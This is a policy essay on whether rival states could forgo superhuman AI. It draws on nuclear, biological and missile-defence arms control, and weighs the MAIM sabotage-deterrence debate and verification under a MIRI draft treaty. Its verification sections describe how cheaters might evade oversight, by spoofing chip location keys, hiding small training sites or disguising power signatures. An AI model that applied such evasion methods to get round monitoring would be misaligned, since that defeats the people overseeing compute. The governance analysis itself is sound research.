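If the United States had held back in 1950, it would therefore have faced a Soviet programme that already existed. Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way.

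But American decisions did speed up the Soviet programme. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov reports that Soviet officials met to discuss the bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that the government ordered a one-megaton weapon before the end of February. The device they tested in August 1953 released about 400 kilotons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. About 80% of that energy came from fission, and the design could not be scaled up without limit as later ones could. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) argues that it was still a useful weapon and an important step towards better ones. Soviet scientists found the far more powerful two-stage design in the spring of 1954, after a huge American test had convinced them that such a design existed. If the United States had not developed a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union would probably still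 have built one like the device it tested in 1953, but might have taken much longer to find the two-stage design.

Herbert York, a physicist who later directed an American weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the scientific advisers who had opposed developing the bomb were basically correct. He thought that even if the United States had done nothing until the Soviet test of 1953, it would have had time to catch up, and its lead in atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because any president who had held back and then faced a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage at home.

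Bundy defended Truman's choice but thought the president's advisers had framed it too narrowly. They gave him a choice between building the bomb and renouncing it alone, and nobody presented Fermi and Rabi's alternative as a serious option. Secrecy kept the debate to a handful of people, and Truman wanted to decide before the public could join it. A test ban would have let both countries continue their calculations while it lasted, so the United States would have risked little by proposing one. Stalin might well have refused. But neither country gave up the bomb in 1950, and neither had asked the other to. The case is therefore strong evidence that states won't give up such a weapon alone, but much weaker evidence that they won't agree to give it up together.

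### The Baruch Plan

The Americans had some reason not to ask the Soviet Union, which had rejected a 1946 offer to control atomic energy jointly. Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and Dean Acheson, who was secretary of state by 1949, had helped draft that offer.

Under their plan, an international authority would have controlled the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity, so that no country could secretly turn a power programme into a weapons programme. Truman sent Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it at the United Nations. Baruch added fixed penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them, according to a US government history by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could guarantee that no other state was able to build one, according to the Carnegie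 Endowment (2005).

Baruch's proposals would have required the Soviet Union to let inspectors in and abandon its own programme while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the weapons first. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. At the end of 1946, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it from going further.

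Some scholars blame the plan's terms for its failure. A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues found that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a rival will not think an AI agreement fair if it preserves one country's lead. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China, made only once the United States was clearly winning, would have the same problem.

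Soviet documents suggest that fairer terms would not have won Stalin's agreement to the Baruch Plan. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) draws on Stalin's correspondence. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. When a Soviet scientist warned that the government looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection, Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control, and he later approved a Soviet proposal for inspectors. Holloway thinks this made sense as a way to deny the Americans a political victory, whether or not Stalin wanted a deal. For the same reason, governments' public support for keeping AI under control is weak evidence that they would accept limits on it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin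 understood Truman would not give up his.

Distrust therefore seems to have been the deeper cause, with the terms giving Stalin an easy reason to refuse. The two are hard to separate completely, since the order in which each side had to disarm mattered so much only because neither trusted the other to finish. The plan restrained no country, and the American monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of 1949.

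### Biological weapons

In 1969 the US government accepted the argument from Oppenheimer's committee that it had rejected in 1950. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks. He did not make these decisions conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

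Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His military reasons for giving them up were at least as important. Trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could infect people over a very large area, but they acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anyone attacked the country with germs. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so developing them further would have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

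American officials could believe that the Soviet Union would keep its biological weapons and still think the United States was better off without its own. The United States gave them up despite the rivalry because it could already kill millions of people with nuclear weapons, and biological weapons added very little to that ability.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

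The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to do civilian work but prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were doing the same.

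The United States has forgone biological weapons for more than fifty years. For about twenty of those years its main rival, the Soviet Union, was cheating on an enormous scale, yet the United States came to no obvious harm. A state that had renounced superhuman AI could hardly count on the same luck, because its other weapons might not deter or defeat a rival that had built it.

### Missile defences

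In 1967 the Soviet Union was building a system to protect Moscow from nuclear missiles, and the United States was planning one of its own. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that year that such defences would only lead each side to build more missiles. Kosygin objected that there was nothing wrong with weapons that protected people.

By 1972 the Soviet government had changed its mind and accepted limits on missile defences. An attacker could overwhelm interceptors by adding warheads and decoys, usually for less than the defender would spend on more interceptors. Each side also worried that a defence might tempt the other to strike first, since even a mediocre system might stop the few missiles left to retaliate after a first strike. Soviet leaders also wanted a deal because they feared American technology, and Nixon because his missile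 defence programme had weak support in the Senate, where it survived a 1969 vote only because his vice president broke a tie.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota and shut it down within months. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This monitoring detected a violation in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials defended the radar for years, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and agreed to tear it down.

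President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and no longer saw Russia as the main threat. Russia had not gained an advantage by cheating. The treaty had suited two rivals that were mostly worried about each other, and it failed when the United States became more worried about other countries. Russian president Vladimir Putin cited the American withdrawal when he presented new nuclear weapons in 2018.

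The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have lasted as long as it did because a national missile defence takes many years to build. A country that saw its rival start building one could respond long before it worked, so neither side needed to trust the other very much. An agreement on AI would have the same advantage only if building superhuman AI took longer than detecting a violation.

### Where superhuman AI fits

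| | Military value to those deciding | Visibility to a rival | Civilian use | Danger to the builder itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High, though the scientific advisers doubted it | Tests yes, research no | None known | Mostly through war |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Very high | Mines and plants, given inspectors | Power and medicine | Mostly through war |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | Very poor | Overlaps with medicine | Leaks and epidemics |
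| Missile defences, 1972 | Doubtful | Good | Almost none | A larger arms race |
| Superhuman AI | Possibly decisive | Data centres yes, their work much less | Very large | Loss of control |

In military value, superhuman AI looks most like the weapons that no state gave up, but the comparison is not exact. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. A state that accepted slightly weaker AI than its rival would therefore give up much less than a state that had no bomb at all. This argument fits the AI of 2026 better than it fits a system that could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which the Joint Chiefs' word "intolerable" would describe.

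Some parts of AI development are easier for outsiders to monitor than others. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that outsiders can monitor. Large data centres are easy to find, but the software in them is much harder to assess, and Rendall and colleagues note that even tests of its capabilities are imprecise. AI has no equivalent of the thermonuclear explosion that Fermi and Rabi expected to detect from abroad. Without new ways to monitor chips, an agreement on AI could resemble the biological convention more than the missile treaty.

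AI differs from the hydrogen bomb most in its civilian uses. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend giving up the Super partly because civilians would lose nothing, while superhuman AI might cure diseases and make its owners extremely rich. Planners in 1946 faced a milder form of this problem with nuclear power. The only solution they found was to hand the whole industry to an international body, which nobody has tried with an industry the size of AI.

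The danger to the builder is harder to compare and probably matters most. The hydrogen bomb endangered Americans mostly through the possibility of war, and in 1950 many of them thought that having the bomb made war less likely. It resembles the technology in the earlier illustration with almost no risk of losing control, for which the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Superhuman AI could harm its makers even if they had no rivals. If governments believed that risk was high, they would be playing a coordination game, and the 1950 decision would be a poor guide to what they would do.

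### How much the record supports each side

A pessimist can explain all four outcomes by saying that rivals give up only weapons they don't much need. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and both superpowers limited missile defences that seemed unlikely to work. When a weapon looked decisive, both built it. Even the apparent successes were limited, since the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons convention from the start and the United States left the missile defence treaty when its interests changed. Discussing Hatz's work, Boudreaux and colleagues add that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Both had thousands of bombs by then.

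The Soviet biological programme is another reason for pessimism. Of the weapons in the table, biological weapons are the most like AI in that they can escape and harm the people who made them. Soviet germs escaped and killed Soviet citizens, yet the programme kept growing. A government can evidently tolerate considerable danger from its own weapons, at least while the deaths number in the dozens and it can keep them secret.

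The best argument for optimism is that Truman and his advisers never tested joint restraint on the hydrogen bomb. They treated a unilateral promise as the only alternative to building it, just as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway had left out the possibility that nobody would build. The missile treaty also shows that deeply hostile states can keep an agreement for decades, without first becoming friendlier or more trusting, if each can see what the other is doing and has time to respond.

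These precedents may also be weaker evidence than their supporters hope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that borrows from arms control, acknowledges that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms are feasible but not that they will work. For example, more than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not stop the largest biological weapons programme in history.

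I think the pessimist explains the past better, but how that explanation applies to AI depends on whether governments will come to see superhuman AI as a danger to themselves, and we can't tell that from the four cases. There is some historical reason to doubt that they will. Matthew Rendall, introducing his study of the bomb on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's survival. He thinks this helps explain why states built them and still have them. People now disagree about AI in much the same way.

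### Weapons that few people remember

These cases are well known because the weapons were frightening or the negotiations dramatic, so they are not a fair sample of the times when states could have built a weapon and didn't. Nuclear cases are especially overrepresented. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major arms control agreements with such requirements, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

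Successful restraint is easy to overlook because weapons that are never built leave little evidence, and a list of states that raced would leave out those that chose to stop. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Sweden worked towards a bomb for years but gave up in the 1960s, even though the Soviet Union, its most likely enemy, had thousands of nuclear weapons. Sweden could, however, hope for American help in a war. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as the Soviet threat it had built them against was fading.

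The bias can also run the other way. In the report opposing the Super, Oppenheimer's committee also listed radioactive poisons for use in war among the possible products of a new reactor. Neither superpower is known to have made them a standard weapon, probably because ordinary bombs were better. If most forgotten cases are like this, counting them would make restraint look common without showing that states give up anything they badly want.

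Secret cheating also makes the record look better than it was. In 1978, a historian would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the violations of it were still secret. States may have violated other agreements without being discovered yet.

A fairer test would start with a list of weapons that governments believed were feasible and valuable, chosen without knowing which were later built. Four famous cases can't show how often restraint would succeed on such a list, but they do show that rivalry doesn't always prevent it. Nixon gave up biological weapons even though he expected the Soviet Union to keep them. He could do so because he had nuclear weapons, which were better.

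## Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Nixon chose to give up biological weapons, and both superpowers agreed to the missile treaty. But a state might also hold back from building superhuman AI because it expects a rival to sabotage the attempt. This would be Chalmers's active prevention, carried out by states against each other. If it worked, fear of rivals, which is supposed to make restraint impossible, would instead enforce it without a treaty.

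*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers are already in this position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that rivals would see their survival at stake either way and would disable a superintelligence project before it was finished. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

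A state would escalate in steps, first spying on its rival's AI projects, then secretly sabotaging them, then launching open cyberattacks. If that failed, it could strike data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is non-proliferation, in which states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The third is competitiveness, in which the United States strengthens itself, for example by making more AI chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off its supply.

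Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A company's human researchers might build a superhuman system with AI's help without ever starting such a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the stalemate only "postpones" superintelligence, and they end by imagining a slow recursion that states supervise together. Even if MAIM worked as designed, it would be a slower route to superintelligence rather than a way of forgoing it.

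The claim that MAIM describes the present is doubtful. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think this way. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no imminent defeat. The American approval of H200 chip sales to China fits this finding, because a government that saw Chinese superintelligence as a mortal threat would be unlikely to allow them.

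Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics who doubted that governments had enough foresight. They argued that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. That is probably true, but a government can prepare such attacks without having decided to stop a rival's superintelligence.

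David Abecassis set out what deterrence requires in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier AI development. His checklist has seven conditions, which overlap. With one that he left out, about how the rival treats a state that complies, they come down to five:

- There is a line that a state must cross to build superintelligence, and both sides can recognise it.
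- The rival can see the state crossing it.
- The rival can stop the project, or make it too costly.
- The state believes that the rival would do so.
- The state expects its rival to leave it in peace if it stays behind the line.

### A line both sides can recognise

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so the leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis likewise expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow smoothly. That growth may already be happening. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

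Drawing the line earlier, at models that could do AI research if someone let them, has other problems. Abecassis notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to get better performance from a model after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but is still more careful than it would be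 if NATO countries never did. Mild attacks could also show a state that it is getting close to the line.

Vague threats like these work against acts that a government knows are hostile and can easily avoid, but companies do AI research every day for profit. A vague threat might deter a government from suddenly automating all its AI research, but it would do much less to stop companies from doing so gradually.

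### Seeing it crossed

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, focuses on how little rivals can see of each other's progress in AI. Arnold also warns that a sudden jump in capability could catch a rival off guard. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might finish too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years.

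A slow recursion would be easier for the rival to notice but would give it less reason to attack, because, as Delaney points out, no country may ever gain a decisive lead if progress is slow enough. MAIM therefore works best at intermediate speeds, where the rival has both the time and a reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of attack to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A threat to attack when a rival crosses the line gives no leverage to a state that can't see the line being crossed. That state would have to threaten targets it could see, such as ordinary AI projects or unrelated assets, and states usually resist that kind of blackmail.

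Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so for now spies may be able to see enough for deterrence to work. But deterrence then depends on security staying bad. Delaney makes the same point when he includes not pursuing level 5 security, the highest level, among his policies for those who prefer MAIM to an American race. The non-proliferation part of the strategy conflicts with this, since it requires companies to protect their models from terrorists. A middle level of security might keep out criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Aschenbrenner wanted a national project to keep out both, which would leave China unsure how far the project had advanced.

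### Stopping the project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay AI development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI computing runs on different kinds of hardware and is split among many operators, who could switch their machines off before an attack reached them all. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both continue, more slowly. He admits this is a small sample.

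Physical attacks have a similar problem. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres used for frontier AI are too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which showed that commercial data centres can become military targets. But damaging a few sites is much easier than ending a superpower's AI programme.

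Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also asked why the threat should deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, and so might as well try. In the earlier illustration, with a 10% risk of losing control, building superhuman AI is worth 8 to a state whose rival holds back, and a world without it is worth 0. If being sabotaged returns the state to 0, trying is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If being sabotaged leaves it at −2, sabotage has to succeed more than 80% of the time to deter it. That threshold falls to 50% at −8 and 20% at −32.

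Unreliable sabotage therefore deters only when combined with heavy punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, and warns that threats of punishment are usually more likely to lead to escalation than threats to make a project fail. He concedes that leaders who dislike risk might give up even without the threat of punishment if they thought failure was likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because the state would have to spend money protecting its projects, might choose safer research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are reasons to expect the threat to slow a project rather than end it.

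### Whether a rival would attack

An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, so a state would need to have a lot to gain from attacking. The table gives the highest chance of nuclear war at which attacking is still the better choice, assuming a 30% risk of losing control. At that risk, a rival's superhuman AI is worth −44 to the state considering an attack. Nuclear war is assumed to be as bad as loss of control, at −100. If it doesn't attack, a state that can't catch up has to accept the rival's AI, while a state level with its rival can race, which is worth −30.

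| Chance that the attack ends the project | State that can't catch up | State level with its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | never worthwhile |
| 50% | 28% | 10% |
| 75% | 37% | 21% |

The invented values make some of these chances alarmingly high, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A state with a good chance in the race has less reason to attack. China is only months behind the United States and may prefer to keep up. Delaney notes that Russia, with its weak AI industry, has more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a country might even choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

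An attacker must also believe that superintelligence is possible and close. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of the factors that might lead a state to attack. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning governments about superintelligence is therefore risky, because a leader who takes the warning seriously may become less willing to build it but more willing to bomb a rival's data centres.

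Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

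A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Delaney adds that the United States might mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one.

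Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A closer precedent is the Soviet bomb programme, which the United States did not attack even while it had a nuclear monopoly, although some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that ideas about acceptable conduct will change once officials understand the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments had years after Hiroshima to get used to that idea, and they may have much less time with superintelligence.

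The milder threats are much easier to believe, because states already break into each other's networks and a secret cyberattack is less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But the attacks a rival would most readily carry out are also the least likely to stop a project.

### Peace for those who comply

A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to stop only if stopping makes it safer. The same data centres can run ordinary AI or automate AI research, so a rival may be unable to tell a state that has complied from one that is about to cheat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia.

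Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They say their proposals would reduce it by having governments discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation and accept inspections. They are right that states could panic without having heard of MAIM. But they also say that cyber commands need little excuse to act, and if agencies are going to sabotage each other's AI anyway, a government gains little by complying.

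Secret attacks make this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. But if Russia secretly damaged an American data centre while the United States was complying, American officials might blame China and conclude that restraint had gained them nothing.

The state making the threat also has to limit its own AI development. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably agree to do so. This is plausible if China's main fear is that someone will lose control of AI. If China mainly fears American domination, it would still want to build superhuman AI itself, and would do best to sabotage the United States while continuing its own work. Delaney expects this would probably lead the United States to escalate.

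### Slower building and hidden building

In December 2025 Delaney estimated a chance of about 25% that this kind of rivalry would slow AI by at least six months. He multiplied three probabilities: 70% that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it then attacks, and 60% that the United States then backs down. But his second step already requires the attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, so his figures imply a chance of about 42% for such a delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures are guesses, and neither is an estimate of the chance that states forgo superintelligence.

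States that expected attacks would also have reason to hide their work. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

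Hiding a project may also get easier. A commenter on Delaney's review calculated that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could fit a project of that size into a small secret site. The commenter expected a few years of low-level sabotage, which would delay superintelligence somewhat, and then rapid development in secret. That would be bad even for those who wanted a delay, because the most dangerous work would happen under pressure and out of sight.

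Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so he thinks neither country will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He wants the United States to keep up with its rivals, watch them closely, and disperse and protect its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience, and say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. These proposals might well make war less likely, but they would do so by removing the pressure that MAIM relies on to restrain states.

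### From threats to an agreement

Sabotage could matter most where governments disagree about the danger, because in the game models the less worried government decides the outcome. If the more worried government could credibly threaten to ruin its rival's project, it could make the rival hold back. With such a threat, a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would have some influence over an American president who did not share that fear.

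By threatening to disrupt the American project, China could also demand better terms than in the deal Aschenbrenner imagined, and demand them earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would lead naturally to cooperation, because states that feared sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections, and no wary state would agree to halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. Delaney agrees that verification would decide whether the arrangement lasted or someone secretly broke out of it.

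Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival could more easily detect that the line had been crossed, and would have more time to act. Of the proposals for deterrence, this comes closest to making states forgo superhuman AI, since it is meant to prevent advanced AI development altogether. However, states would also lose some of the benefits of less dangerous AI, and a state that wouldn't risk war over an intelligence recursion is even less likely to do so over a chip factory.

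States could instead agree on limits first and then threaten to enforce them by force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a treaty would publish its rules, so a target would know in advance what would provoke an attack. But the threat would work best against small countries outside the agreement, because members that attacked the United States or China would face the same risk of nuclear war as any other attacker.

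## Restraint by agreement: verification and the US–China talks

Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other into keeping a treaty on AI, so each would have to keep it willingly, and would do so only while it was confident enough that the other was too. The argument's fourth premise, once corrected, is that no state can be that confident. Whether this is true depends partly on what inspectors could detect and partly on what governments would let them see.

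### How reliable inspection would have to be

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Suppose a government enters an agreement thinking that its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and inspectors then find nothing wrong. If inspections catch cheating 75% of the time, the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating should fall from 50% to 20%. The table gives the lowest detection rate at which a clean inspection makes holding back the better choice, using the values in the earlier illustration. In the last column, defeat is again as bad as loss of control.

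| Risk of losing control | Rival's safe win worth −20 | Rival's safe win worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |
| 20% | 75% | 92% |
| 30% | none needed | 62% |
| 50% | none needed | none needed |

A more suspicious government needs better inspectors. If it starts out 80% sure that its rival will cheat, the required chance of detection rises from the 75% in the table to 94%. The inspectors also have to find the violation early enough for the government to respond.

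Verification can't help in the top row, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so it is useful only to governments that already fear the technology a good deal.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025 David Abecassis, who had drawn up the checklist for deterrence, and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt work towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The halt would come before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

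Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. MIRI would keep the council small so that the council could change the rules quickly. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and might face sanctions for staying out. MIRI wants every country to join because it thinks an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both powers, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

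The main limit is on training, which MIRI measures by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could do smaller ones. People could keep using existing models. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce something dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have banned that training run.

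Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly an H100's rate in training, they would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A single cluster of the permitted size is therefore nearly harmless by MIRI's standard. But a hundred such clusters, costing $50 million, could reach 10^24 in a week if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between the clusters would waste much of their computing power, but even at a tenth of full speed they would take only about ten weeks.

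The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would enforce all this with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then with ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project heading for superintelligence, which is close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

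MIRI is frank about the politics. It accepts that the will to sign such a treaty doesn't exist, and offers a version that countries could adopt in stages. It lists the costs as well:

- the world would go without some useful AI
- industry and financial markets would lose money
- inspections might leak secrets
- the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian control, though MIRI thinks fewer than the present course does
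- the United States would give up its lead

Trump would probably find the last of these the hardest to accept, since keeping the lead is the aim he states most often. MIRI replies that no government would tolerate a 10% chance of any other industry killing everyone, but this argument works only on governments that believe the 10% estimate.

### What inspectors could check, and what they could miss

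Aaron Scher, one of the four who wrote the treaty, had earlier surveyed the methods it would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with finding the chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, but it covers only chips that a government declares or that foreign spies have found.

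A chip could also report its own location. It would sign messages with a secret key, and servers around the world would time its replies to estimate where it was. Governments would not have to admit inspectors, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because very few companies make advanced chips, while training can be spread across many small sites. This approach works less well for chips already in circulation. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power was reliable only to within a factor of ten, so inspectors would start without knowing how many chips they were looking for.

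Finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is doing. To allow checks, a data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to confirm that the record is accurate. If the record accounts for nearly all of the chips' working hours, too few are left for a forbidden training run. But neither side has computers that the other trusts with its secrets, and Scher and Thiergart say building them would be difficult. Inspectors could instead look for signs of training from outside, for example by measuring how much electricity the chips draw, but a government determined to cheat could probably disguise those signs.

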